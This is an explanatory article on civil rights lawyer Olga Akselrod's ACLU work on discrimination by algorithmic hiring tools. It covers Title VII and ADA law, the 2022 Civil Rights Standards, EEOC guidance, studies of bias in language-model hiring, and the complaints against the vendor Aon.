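# Olga Akselrod on algorithmic hiring tools and employment discrimination law

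## The hiring tools, the law that governs them, and Akselrod's case against them

Olga Akselrod is a civil rights lawyer and senior counsel in the Racial Justice Program of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). She leads its work on algorithmic discrimination in employment, the discrimination that arises when employers use software to sort, score or reject applicants. According to her ACLU biography, she joined in December 2019 after 13 years at the Innocence Project, which seeks to exonerate wrongfully convicted people. She was senior staff attorney and director of intake and evaluation there. She has published much of her case against hiring software with colleagues or in filings that the ACLU signs as an organisation, so claims attributed to her are often shared.

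Hiring software is now common. *How Artificial Intelligence Might Prevent You From Getting Hired* (Akselrod and Venzke, 2023) cited reports that 70 per cent of companies, and 99 per cent of the Fortune 500, used AI-based or other automated tools in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) put the share of US employers that screen or rank applicants with algorithms above 90 per cent. These figures cover tools as different as a filter that rejects anyone without a driving licence and a program that grades a recorded interview.

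### What the tools take in and what they give out

A selection procedure is any test, interview, score or filter that an employer uses to decide whom to hire or promote. Employers often buy automated procedures from the vendors that build them, and the applicant may notice only that the application link leads to another company's website.

A résumé screener takes the text of an application, sometimes with answers to a few knockout questions, and returns a rank or a decision to advance or reject the applicant. Simple versions match keywords and required qualifications. Newer ones can give the résumé and job description to a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, and ask it for a rank or decision.

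Personality tests use multiple-choice questions about an applicant's outlook, or what she would do in a given situation, to score traits such as positivity or extroversion. The ACLU's *Know Your Digital Rights* (2023), a guide for job seekers, warns that these tests may have no right or wrong answers and may include questions about how a photo or a word makes the applicant feel.

Cognitive tests measure things like memory and processing speed, and some vendors present them as small video games. The best understood example is pymetrics, a vendor whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained. An applicant plays 12 or 16 short games, and the software turns the play into numerical features. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier (a program that sorts cases into two classes) to distinguish the play of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random profiles in its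 own database. The classifier gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. The employer sees "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications scored below 0.5, and with some 2,400 applications per position, it is unlikely that anyone looked at those again. The vendor keeps the features for 330 days and reuses them when the applicant applies to other employers that use it, so one bad session affects those applications too.

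In a recorded video interview, the applicant answers set questions without a live interviewer. Software may then analyse word choice, tone, pitch and facial movement and return trait scores or a recommendation, or a person may watch the recording instead. The applicant cannot tell which. The review *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) cites studies in which a headscarf or an object visible in the background changed the personality score.

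### Disparate impact under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers intentional discrimination, called disparate treatment, and disparate impact, where a neutral practice can be unlawful because it excludes a protected group more often and the job does not justify it. Disparate impact matters most for software, since few vendors would write race into a scoring formula. It goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about tests that kept Black workers from promotion. Under that ruling, according to the legal reference site FindLaw, a job requirement must measure the ability to do the specific job, and the employer must prove that it is necessary.

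Congress later wrote the doctrine into the statute. A claim now runs through three stages, which the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 decision, sets out:

1. The applicant shows adverse impact, a measured difference in selection rates between groups.
2. The employer may answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
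3. Even if the employer proves that, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative with less disparate impact that serves its legitimate needs.

Federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, which flags adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Suppose 120 of 200 White applicants (60 per cent) and 21 of 50 Black applicants (42 per cent) pass a test. Dividing 42 by 60 gives 0.70, so the rule flags the test. If three more Black applicants had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the rule would not have flagged it.

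This rule of thumb can mislead in both directions. If only 40 White and 10 Black applicants had taken the test, with 24 and 4 passing, the ratio would be lower still at 0.67, but a gap of that size easily arises by chance among so few people. If 20,000 White applicants passed at 60 per cent and 5,000 Black applicants at 52 per cent, the ratio of 0.87 would be above four-fifths, even though chance would not plausibly explain the gap. Agencies can treat that smaller gap as adverse impact if it also matters in practice.

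The rule and its exceptions come from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact generally counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, meaning the employer has evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The evidence can show that scores correlate with how well people do the work, that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, or that the test measures a characteristic important to success in the job. Anyone defending a personality test has to rely on the first or third kind of evidence, because answering questions about one's own optimism is not a sample of the work in any job. The Guidelines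 do not require validation for a procedure that has no adverse impact.

The Guidelines do not bind courts as a statute would. Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as the EEOC (2026) acknowledged in its regulatory plan. The agency has since sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would not change the three stages, which are in the text of Title VII.

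### Screen-out and disability questions under the ADA

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans job discrimination against qualified disabled people. The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022) applied the law to hiring tools. The CHRO Association's *EEOC Issues First Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Use by Employers* (2022) identified the agency's three concerns: tools that screen out people who could do the job, employers with no process for accommodation, and software that elicits medical information.

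Screen-out is the ADA's term for a test or criterion that excludes a person, or tends to exclude a class of people, because of disability. For example, an applicant with a hand tremor might apply for a job reviewing contracts and have to play a game that scores how fast she clicks. The tremor slows her down, and the program returns "do not recommend". To bring a claim, she has to connect the tremor to the score and the score to the rejection. She does not need the pass rates of other disabled applicants, because the statute covers tests that screen out an individual as well as a class. The employer can defend the test as job-related and necessary, but that would be hard here because reviewing contracts doesn't require fast clicking.

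Group statistics would rarely help her anyway. Blindness, depression and dyslexia affect test performance in unrelated ways, so a single pass rate for "disabled applicants" averages unrelated effects. Applicants also don't have to disclose a disability, so the employer has no reliable count. The four-fifths rule covers only race, sex and ethnic group. A vendor can therefore report that its test meets the rule for every group in the Guidelines, even if the test wrongly fails her.

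Employers must also provide reasonable accommodation unless it would cause undue hardship. An accommodation is a change to the test or the process that gives a disabled applicant an equal chance, such as an untimed version of the test. The employment law firm Littler read the EEOC's document to mean that an employer would probably be liable if its vendor failed to accommodate an applicant, even if the employer didn't know about the request.

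The ADA separately bars employers from making disability-related inquiries, which are questions likely to reveal a disability, before a conditional job offer. A form that asks for diagnoses plainly breaks this rule, but it is less clear whether personality questions do. They do not ask about a condition, but Mimbela and Akselrod argued in a May 2024 ACLU article that they often capture traits directly linked with characteristics of autism, depression and anxiety. The ACLU has made the same argument against the vendor Aon's tests.

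### The argument of August 2023

Akselrod, then a senior staff attorney, wrote the August 2023 article with Cody Venzke, the ACLU's senior policy counsel. They argued that many hiring tools pose "an enormous danger of exacerbating existing discrimination", even though vendors market them as objective.

Their argument begins with training data. Many tools find patterns in records of an employer's workforce and past hiring, and if that hiring favoured some groups, the patterns do too. The pymetrics design, for example, uses current staff as a classifier's positive examples, so the classifier favours applicants who resemble them. If most of the staff come from one group, the classifier gives more weight to whatever that group shares. It also learns to distinguish current staff from other people, rather than good employees from poor ones.

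Removing race from the data leaves in other information that correlates with race, which a hiring tool can use as a proxy. Akselrod and Venzke gave the example of a résumé tool that linked success in the job to being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. The ACLU guide describes another tool that marked down applicants from women's colleges. These anecdotes prove that tools can use proxies, but they don't show how often proxies decide real applications.

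Akselrod and Venzke wrote that personality assessments often measure traits the job doesn't require, such as extroversion or the ability to handle pressure. They added that these traits may reflect the norms of one culture, and that assessing them can screen out people with autism, depression or attention deficit disorder. They were more sceptical of tools that infer personality from a face, a voice or the speed of a mouse click. They doubted that this can be done accurately, and wrote that even an accurate tool would raise the risk of rejecting people for a disability or for their race. An employer cannot show that a score is job-related if it measures nothing, but if it measures something real that disability also affects, the dispute is about whether the tool screens out disabled applicants and what accommodation they are owed.

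Another problem is that applicants often have little or no idea that software scored them, or on what. An applicant who does not know that a game times her clicks has no reason to ask for an untimed version, and a form rejection gives her no reason to suspect discrimination. A few places had begun to require notice by then. The ACLU guide lists Illinois, where employers must explain AI analysis of a video interview and get consent beforehand, and New York City, where they must disclose their use of certain automated tools.

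The article discusses the law only briefly. Its argument is that civil rights statutes bar discrimination in hiring both online and in person, so regulators can already act and individuals can already sue. That seems right for employers, since Title VII regulates practices whatever the technology and the Guidelines apply to any selection procedure used to make an employment decision. It is less settled whether a vendor that never employs the applicant is also liable, which is a central question in the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*. Akselrod and Venzke wanted employers to abandon high-risk tools and submit the rest to outside assessment, and they asked the EEOC to set standards and enforce the law.

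### The comparison with human recruiters

The claim that software exacerbates discrimination implies a comparison with the human recruiters who would otherwise do the sorting, but the article gives no figures for these recruiters, who also discriminate. In the largest American experiment using fictitious job applications, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies and found that the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively White names than for those with distinctively Black names.

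Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the exercise with language models in place of employers. They took 6,007 real entry-level job postings and built pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, so that only the names differed. They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to one profile at a time. Over 24,024 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points, which is wider than the gap among human employers. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points in one small Meta model.

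The reply to Akselrod and Venzke is therefore persuasive on race, at least for recent language models, but it has limits. Gao and colleagues tested bare models with one generic prompt, not any vendor's finished product. A preference for Black names is also discrimination under Title VII, which protects applicants of every race. And gaps this small would seldom breach the four-fifths rule, because a gap of 2.12 points does so only where the favoured group's selection rate is below about 10.6 per cent.

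In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. They wrote eight versions of each résumé, stating different combinations of gender, race and disability status, and had every model choose between two candidates 70,800 times. Models that had gone through alignment, the late stage of training that fits a model to human instructions and preferences, chose Black candidates 8 per cent more often than otherwise identical White ones and women 13 per cent more often than men, but chose disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than non-disabled ones. In matched models from before and after alignment, the training more than doubled the disability penalty.

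Human employers still look worse in Wang and colleagues' comparison. A meta-analysis of 169 field experiments in several countries found 32 per cent fewer positive responses for Black applicants and 41 per cent fewer for disabled ones. But the benchmark depends heavily on the study chosen. The racial gap in the Kline experiment was roughly 9 per cent, and an American experiment on disclosed disability found 26 per cent fewer expressions of interest. The tasks also differ, since a model that must pick one of two candidates lacks the employer's option of answering neither.

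So the software's disability penalty is smaller than the human one on any of these figures, but it still exists, and candidates may not avoid it by withholding their disability status. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, found that language models favoured candidates who stated that they had no disability, even over otherwise identical candidates who declined to answer.

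Evidence from working recruiters is scarcer. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there could consult a list of recommended candidates or go straight to searching the database. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's, and those who looked at the recommendations before searching produced the fairest lists. But the recruiters chose when to consult the recommendations, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so the study is weak evidence of how managers judge ordinary CVs.

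The stronger half of the reply, I'd-rather-have-a-test as an employer might put it, is that someone can check a standard test.

When a recruiter relies on a hunch, there is no score to audit. The U.S. Supreme Court extended disparate-impact claims to subjective selection in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), but the applicant still has to reconstruct how the decision was made. The Uniform Guidelines lean towards scored procedures. An employer whose informal procedure has adverse impact should remove the impact, replace the procedure with a scored one and validate it, or otherwise justify the informal procedure in law.

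The pymetrics records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But employers hire for particular jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio for each position, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data. About a quarter of all applications submitted by Black applicants were for those positions.

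This supports the proxy argument better than the lacrosse anecdote does, because the games contain no names or other overt demographic information and pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model before use. But it is evidence only about adverse impact, because Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the scores predict performance. An employer might still justify some of the disparities. The researchers also had to rely on the minority of applicants who reported their race.

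They also found a harm that a single biased recruiter cannot cause. Of the people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4 per cent got "do not recommend" for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In the Kline experiment, where many separate employers did the screening, rejections fitted the pattern of independent decisions. But the uniformity of pymetrics' screening also let the researchers run an experiment that nobody could run on human interviewers. They had pymetrics score 939 past applicants on 495 of its models, and every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them.

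All of this depended on pymetrics handing over its records, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the research. A rejected applicant has no such agreement, may not know that a program scored her, and cannot calculate the selection rates that a Title VII claim starts with. Experts could check the test, but that is of little use to her until someone with access to the data does so.

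## The call for federal rules and the 2022 Civil Rights Standards, 2020 to 2024

Rejected applicants cannot audit the programs that scored them, so from 2020 the ACLU and its allies asked governments to make employers and vendors do it. In July 2020, the ACLU and 25 other organisations signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies*. The Principles cover nondiscrimination, job-relatedness, notice and explanation, auditing, and oversight, mostly in general terms. They state more specifically that a mere correlation between a trait and job performance should not excuse adverse impact, and that oversight cannot depend on applicants knowing that someone has wronged them. The signatories did not call for a ban on any type of tool. They described face and voice analysis as inaccurate for people of colour and transgender people,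 but asked only for careful design, testing and accommodation.

A year later, in July 2021, the groups took their case to the Biden administration in a memo, *Urging the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination*. Yu, Rieke and Duarte wrote it for the research and advocacy group Upturn, and the ACLU and six other organisations joined them. They noted that, as of January 2021, the EEOC had not acted on any complaint about new hiring technology. Since applicants seldom know enough to complain, the groups asked the agency to consider Commissioner charges, which are formal accusations that a member of the Commission files without waiting for a victim to complain. They also asked it to use its existing power to study employers' practices and publish the results, and they asked the agencies to rewrite the Uniform Guidelines, which predate the ADA and do not address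 disability or age.

Yu, Rieke and Duarte's *Proposals for the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Discrimination*, a companion letter from 27 organisations to the White House science office, listed Akselrod as a contact. In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Deepen Racial and Economic Inequities*, Akselrod (2021) argued that the administration had to address the ways AI can worsen racial and other inequities, though she granted that its promise of economic growth was seductive.

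### What the Standards would require

*Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022) turned these ideas into draft rules. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy group, wrote the Standards with the American Association of People with Disabilities, the ACLU, the Leadership Conference, the National Women's Law Center and Upturn. Akselrod's name does not appear in the document, so its terms should be attributed to her employer, the ACLU, and the five other groups rather than to her. The Standards have no legal force, but were meant for legislators, industry groups and employers to draw on.

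The 2022 Civil Rights Standards cover any standardised assessment that a vendor sells, or that an employer uses on at least 100 people a year. A paper multiple-choice test counts, because someone marks it with a fixed key.

Under the Standards, a test could measure only a person's ability to perform the essential functions of the job, meaning its fundamental duties. The Uniform Guidelines accept a correlation between scores and work performance, but the Standards would also require the employer to explain why the trait should help someone do the job. Suppose a résumé screener finds that people who live near a warehouse get better ratings there. If the only explanation is that they arrive on time more often, the employer could not rely on the finding, because punctuality has nothing to do with the ability to pick and pack orders. This restriction matters for discrimination because where people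 live also correlates with race.

The Standards would ban "high-risk" procedures outright, meaning tools that analyse emotional state, personality, facial features or movements, body language, gait, tone, pitch or pace of speech, or bodily functions such as heart rate. The enforcement agency could add to this list but not remove anything from it. The ban departs sharply from the 2020 Principles, most of all by including "personality", which covers traditional questionnaires as well as software that reads faces. The Guidelines let an employer defend such a test with evidence of validity, but the Standards would ban it however strong the evidence. The drafters justify the ban by the especially high risk of discrimination, which is persuasive for face analysis but less so for a questionnaire that an auditor could check like any other test.

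For everything else, the main safeguard is an audit. Before an employer first uses a tool, an independent auditor licensed by the enforcement agency would have to establish that it is valid for each position, check it for proxies and test it for adverse impact. The auditor would repeat these checks at least once a year. Under the Guidelines, by contrast, an employer generally needs evidence of validity only if a procedure has adverse impact, and no outsider has to examine it.

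The Standards also change the test for adverse impact. The auditor would use at least one measure of statistical significance and one of effect size, which would avoid the four-fifths rule's errors with very small and very large groups. The audit would cover every characteristic that federal, state or local law protects, while the Guidelines' calculations cover only race, sex and ethnic group.

If the auditor found adverse impact, the employer would have to remove it or show that the tool was the least discriminatory valid method available. Under Title VII, the applicant must show that a better alternative exists, at the third stage of a lawsuit. Moving that burden to the employer, who has the data, is probably the largest legal change in the document.

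Employers and vendors would publish a summary of each audit. For five years or as long as the tool remains in use, whichever is longer, they would also keep the data and code that a later auditor might need. The Center for Democracy & Technology and its co-authors classified vendors as employment agencies, which Title VII already covers, so their definition would largely settle the question of vendor liability in *Mobley v. Workday*. An employer and a vendor could agree by contract on who arranges the audit, but neither could sign away its own liability, and an applicant who won a claim could collect the whole award from either.

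### One applicant's interview

Suppose a woman who stammers applies to an insurer for a job handling claims by email. The insurer screens applicants with recorded video interviews, and its vendor sells two versions of the software. One scores pitch, pace and facial movement. The Standards would make that illegal, so the insurer buys the other, which transcribes the answers and scores the text against a fixed list of points.

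The auditor has tested this version for the claims job and found that it makes more transcription errors when people stammer. The vendor cannot fix the errors, so the insurer lets people type their answers as an accommodation.

The job advert links to a short, plain-language disclosure. The applicant can read there what the interview measures, how that relates to handling claims, how the software scores it and which accommodations applicants may need. She can ask to type her answers. She can also opt out of the software without mentioning her stammer, and the insurer must then assess her another way, such as by human review, and give her the same consideration as everyone else.

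Say she takes the interview aloud and gets a low score. The insurer has to tell her which factors led to it. She learns that she lost marks for not checking the date of the policy, but she remembers mentioning it, so she writes back that the transcript must have left it out. Someone has to read her message before the rejection becomes final, and the insurer has to reassess her if refusing to do so would create a substantial risk of unlawful discrimination. The next annual audit must also take her message into account.

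If the insurer rejects her anyway and she believes it discriminated, she can complain to the agency or go straight to court. If she wins, she gets her actual losses or $500, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. She cannot sue merely because the insurer skipped its audit, since under the Standards only the agency can act on that violation.

### Cost and incentives

The obvious objection to the Standards is expense, because each "position", meaning one job at one employer, would need its own audit before the tool is used and every year afterwards. The pymetrics records cover 1,746 positions, so that vendor and its customers would have needed at least 1,746 audits. Employers would also need the agency's approval before using an automated tool for a position, and they could not cite that approval in court if an applicant later sued.

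The same records are the best argument for paying to audit each position separately. A single audit of the whole product would be much cheaper, but it would have missed the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found in individual positions. For a job with 30 applicants a year, though, an annual audit would include too few people to reveal much about adverse impact.

The Civil Rights Standards would ease some requirements for employers with fewer than 15 full-time staff. These employers would not need a review of their past hiring, and the vendor would handle disclosures for tools it ran on their behalf. They would also not be liable for a vendor's violations if the vendor had knowingly sold them the tool. They would still need an audit for each position.

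The Center for Democracy & Technology and its co-authors did not estimate what all this would cost. They argued against lighter rules on the grounds that workers are at an extreme information disadvantage and that recent proposals, which they did not name, would set "very weak notice, audit, and fairness standards" for automated tools.

A harder problem is that the Standards' definition of a selection procedure excludes a recruiter's unscored hunch, although the Uniform Guidelines cover informal procedures too. An employer who found the audits too burdensome could therefore go back to unstructured interviews and avoid the new duties entirely. Title VII would still apply, but there would be no score to audit. The opt-out carries a similar risk when the alternative is human review.

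### Moore's testimony and the EEOC's two documents

In January 2023, ReNika Moore, director of the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, presented the Standards to the EEOC at a public hearing. She thanked Akselrod and her colleague Marissa Gerchick for helping to prepare the testimony. It included much of what Akselrod and Venzke published that August, such as the example of the lacrosse player named Jared and the doubts about mouse clicks.

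Moore (2023), in *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems*, also compared AI tools with human recruiters, which the August article does not do. She acknowledged that few controlled tests existed, then cited a 2022 white paper by Learning Collider in which a standard AI tool selected 50 per cent fewer Black applicants than people did. Gao and colleagues later tested language models and found no gap that large.

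Moore asked the EEOC for five things:

- guidance on Title VII and age discrimination, to match what it had published on the ADA
- detailed standards for audits and transparency, with the Civil Rights Standards as one model
- more enforcement, including Commissioner charges over the riskiest tools
- technical studies of hiring tools, with public results
- guidance on when vendors and online platforms are themselves liable

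The ACLU repeated the list eight days later in its *Comment on Draft Strategic Enforcement Plan* (2023), which gives Moore and Akselrod as contacts.

The EEOC issued the ADA document that Moore wanted it to build on in May 2022. It told employers that they may be responsible for a discriminatory test even if an outside vendor developed it, and for the acts of a vendor authorised to act for them. It also warned that vendors who call a tool "bias-free" are usually referring to race and sex, which tells an employer little about disability. A validated test can still discriminate against people with disabilities. For example, a memory game may measure memory accurately in most people but reject a blind applicant with an excellent memory because she cannot see the screen.

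The EEOC's position on personality questions also complicates the argument Mimbela and Akselrod made about them in 2024. The agency wrote that asking whether friends describe an applicant as generally optimistic is not a disability-related inquiry, even if the answer is somehow related to a mental health diagnosis. But it added that the test may still unlawfully screen out an applicant with major depression who answers no and loses the job as a result.

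Moore got the first item on her list, at least for Title VII, in May 2023. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) confirmed that the Uniform Guidelines apply to algorithmic tools and that passing the four-fifths rule does not guarantee that a tool is lawful. An employer could be liable even if the vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool had no adverse impact. The EEOC added that developing an algorithm often produces several versions that work about equally well, and that failing to adopt a less discriminatory version considered during development may create liability. This comes close to the Standards' search for alternatives, but the document did not require an audit and covered only how to measure adverse impact, not validation. Neither this document nor the ADA one was binding, and the agency has since removed both from its website.

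In a statement the ACLU (2023) released the same day, Akselrod called the Title VII document "a good step forward". She said that it and the earlier guidance made clear that employers "must carefully vet" these tools before and after adopting them. The EEOC used softer wording, writing that employers "may want to ask" the vendor about adverse impact and that it "encourages" them to keep checking. Akselrod also said that employers should not use the tools without giving applicants notice and a way to appeal. Both demands are in the Standards but not in the Title VII document.

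### What the coalition still wanted

In January 2024, the ACLU, Upturn and four other groups sent the EEOC a letter titled *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination*. They praised the two documents but pointed out that the full Commission had not voted on them. The groups argued that formal guidance approved by a vote would carry more weight in court and give employers a stronger reason to comply. They wanted the guidance to say that employers must tell applicants, before an assessment, what a tool measures and how, so that disabled applicants can ask for accommodations.

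They also returned to vendor liability, which the EEOC had addressed only from the employer's side. Six days before the letter, a federal judge had dismissed the claims in *Mobley v. Workday* but allowed the plaintiff to amend them. The groups asked the EEOC to explain when a vendor counts as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent. Upturn and its co-signatories argued that vendor liability mattered because small businesses often cannot check a vendor's claims, and a single case against a vendor addresses a tool that many employers use.

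By then the EEOC had brought its first case over an automated hiring system, alleging that iTutorGroup's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company agreed to pay $365,000 to settle. Discrimination through a fixed age limit is much easier to prove than discrimination through the proxies and correlations that worried the coalition.

Like the Standards, H.1873, a bill then pending in Massachusetts, called for repeated checks. According to the Upturn letter, the bill would require an updated impact assessment when there are "material changes" to a system, while the Standards call for an audit every year regardless. The difference matters because a tool can develop adverse impact with no change to its code if different people start applying.

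In March 2024 the ACLU and the National Women's Law Center wrote to the Labor Department, which President Biden had ordered to publish best practices on AI for employers and hiring guidance for federal contractors. Their joint letter, *Recommendations for Preventing Bias and Discrimination in Employment* (National Women's Law Center, 2024), listed Akselrod as one of two contacts and urged the department to incorporate both the 2020 Principles and the 2022 Standards into those documents.

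The two groups also pointed out that job advertising can exclude people before they apply. They cited a charge against Facebook's parent company, Meta, over an advert for truck drivers in North Carolina. The advertiser had aimed it at everyone, but 94 per cent of the people who saw it were men. The Standards count targeted job advertising as an employment decision, so an auditor would have to test a targeting tool for adverse impact. The audit matters more here than the other safeguards, because a woman who never sees the advert cannot opt out of an interview or challenge a rejection.

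## The complaints against Aon, from 2023

While the ACLU was pressing federal agencies for new rules, it also tried to use existing law against one vendor, Aon Consulting. The company is part of the professional services group Aon and says it administers more than 30 million tests a year in 90 countries. The ACLU brought two actions over its products.

In late 2023 the ACLU and the Alabama law firm Winston Cooks took the first complaint to the EEOC, filing charges against Aon and an employer that used its tests. They acted for an autistic, biracial (Black and white) applicant who had to take two of the tests, and for others in his position. The charges, which the ACLU (2024) announced in May 2024, allege race and disability discrimination under Title VII and the ADA. The ACLU did not name the employer but described it as a mid-sized company based in the US.

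The ACLU filed the second complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, on 30 May 2024. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* covers the same two tests and a video interview product, and accuses Aon of misleading the people who buy and take them. Akselrod is the first of five ACLU lawyers who signed it, so its arguments are the organisation's and only jointly hers. In her own statement, she said the ACLU was "putting vendors on notice" that they can be liable for discriminatory products and for marketing them deceptively.

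### Why consumer law reaches a hiring test

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A business that buys a test can be a consumer, and the ACLU cites earlier FTC orders that counted job applicants as consumers too.

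This route avoids the unsettled question of whether a vendor is liable under Title VII for people it never employs. It also changes what someone has to prove, because a test with adverse impact can be lawful if it is job-related, but a vendor that advertises it as having "no adverse impact" has still made a false claim. The ACLU found that phrase on several Aon web pages, including one about recruiting drivers. Other pages described the tests as "bias-free", and a guide for applicants included the claim that "there is no possibility of bias". An applicant who believes this has less reason to ask for an accommodation, and the guide discusses accommodations only for problems such as visual or motor impairments.

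Some of these phrases are easier to challenge than others. Sellers can defend vague praise as puffery, meaning talk that nobody would take as fact. The ACLU answers that Aon's statements can be measured, which is clearly true of "no adverse impact" but less so of "fair" or "objective".

The drawback is that only the FTC can enforce Section 5. The ACLU could ask the agency to investigate, stop the claims and make Aon suspend sales until it removed the discrimination, but the ACLU could not take the case to court itself if the agency did nothing.

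### ADEPT-15 and the overlap with autism

ADEPT-15 is a personality test that takes 25 to 30 minutes. It shows applicants pairs of statements like "I work well with other people", and they must choose the one in each pair they agree with more and say how strongly. They cannot skip a pair or agree with both. Aon generally pairs statements that sound equally desirable, so that applicants cannot pick the more flattering one.

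The test is adaptive. After each answer, an algorithm updates its estimate of the applicant's traits and uses that estimate to choose the next pair from a pool of more than 1,000 statements. At the end, the employer can get scores on up to 15 traits, an overall score for job fit, and a script of follow-up interview questions.

The ACLU alleges that these traits are close proxies for autism, depression and anxiety. Its client remembered a statement along the lines of "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". The Autism Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for autism, has nearly the same statement, worded the opposite way. The ACLU matched six ADEPT-15 statements to items on that questionnaire and a similar one. But it had seen very few of the 1,000 statements, and knew some of them only from its client's memory, so the extent of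 the overlap can't be judged from these matches.

The traits that ADEPT-15 measures are better evidence. Aon's "Positivity" covers how happy, optimistic and resilient someone is, and "Liveliness" covers how outgoing and socially confident they are. Ten of the 15 traits come from the Five Factor Model, which divides personality into openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The ACLU cites a 2019 meta-analysis that linked autism to higher neuroticism and lower scores on the other four factors. Another meta-analysis linked depression and anxiety to high neuroticism and low conscientiousness. If ADEPT-15 measures what Aon says it does, autistic applicants should on average score differently from other people.

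Showing that employers reject autistic applicants more often would take further evidence. The ACLU had no ADEPT-15 scores or pass rates for a group of autistic people. Employers can choose which traits to count and how, and the effect on autistic applicants would depend on those choices. The only pass rate for disabled applicants in the FTC complaint comes from a blog post about one customer, in which Aon wrote that candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. This is weak evidence in Aon's favour, since a single figure for all disabilities reveals little about autism.

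For a screen-out claim, the ACLU's client would instead need his own scores and evidence of what the employer did with them.

Aon also claimed that it had developed ADEPT-15 "from the ground up" to have minimal differences by disability status, among other characteristics. The ACLU found only one relevant step in the 166-page technical documentation, which was that outside lawyers had reviewed the statements. As examples of the lawyers' work, Aon gave statements about "seeing", "speaking" or "hearing". The ACLU found no sign that Aon had consulted autistic people or psychologists with expertise in autism.

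The same documentation also describes a reliability test in which Aon had people take ADEPT-15 twice, two weeks apart, and correlated their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. For 10 of the 15 traits, the correlation was below 0.7, the minimum reliability that Aon had told employers in a blog post to accept from a vendor. The lowest, 0.44, was for "Awareness", Aon's version of emotional intelligence and one of the traits closest to the clinical description of autism. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.44 means that more than a third of the people who scored in the top half the first time would score in the bottom half two weeks later.

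A score that unstable cannot predict job performance very well, so an employer would struggle to defend it, which helps the ACLU. But the noise also hurts the ACLU's case, because it would blur any difference in scores between autistic applicants and everyone else.

The ACLU is less convincing when it suggests that the adaptive algorithm may give more extreme statements, and therefore more extreme scores, to applicants who are very high or low on a trait. Adaptive tests choose statements near a person's estimated level to measure that level more precisely, which shouldn't by itself make the score more extreme.

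Akselrod went further than the complaint when she told Law360 that employers "expose themselves to a high risk of liability under the ADA" any time they use personality assessments (Cullen, 2024, *Advocates Say Workplace AI Vendors 'Ignore' Disability Bias*). She reasoned that the tests tend to screen out disabled people without measuring essential job functions, and that they can amount to disability-related inquiries or medical examinations. The first reason is persuasive for many jobs. Aon included ADEPT-15 in a package for drivers and machine operators, and it is hard to see which of a driver's duties depend on liveliness. The second is more doubtful, given the EEOC's view that a question about optimism is not a disability-related inquiry.

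### vidAssess-AI

vidAssess-AI scores recorded video interviews in two steps. A speech-to-text service from IBM first writes a transcript. Then a version of BERT, an early language model that can sort text into categories, tags words and phrases as positive or negative signs of ADEPT-15 traits. An Aon promotional video shows a transcript with green and red circles beside the tagged phrases. The software does not score facial expressions or other visual cues, which Aon said it left out to avoid introducing bias.

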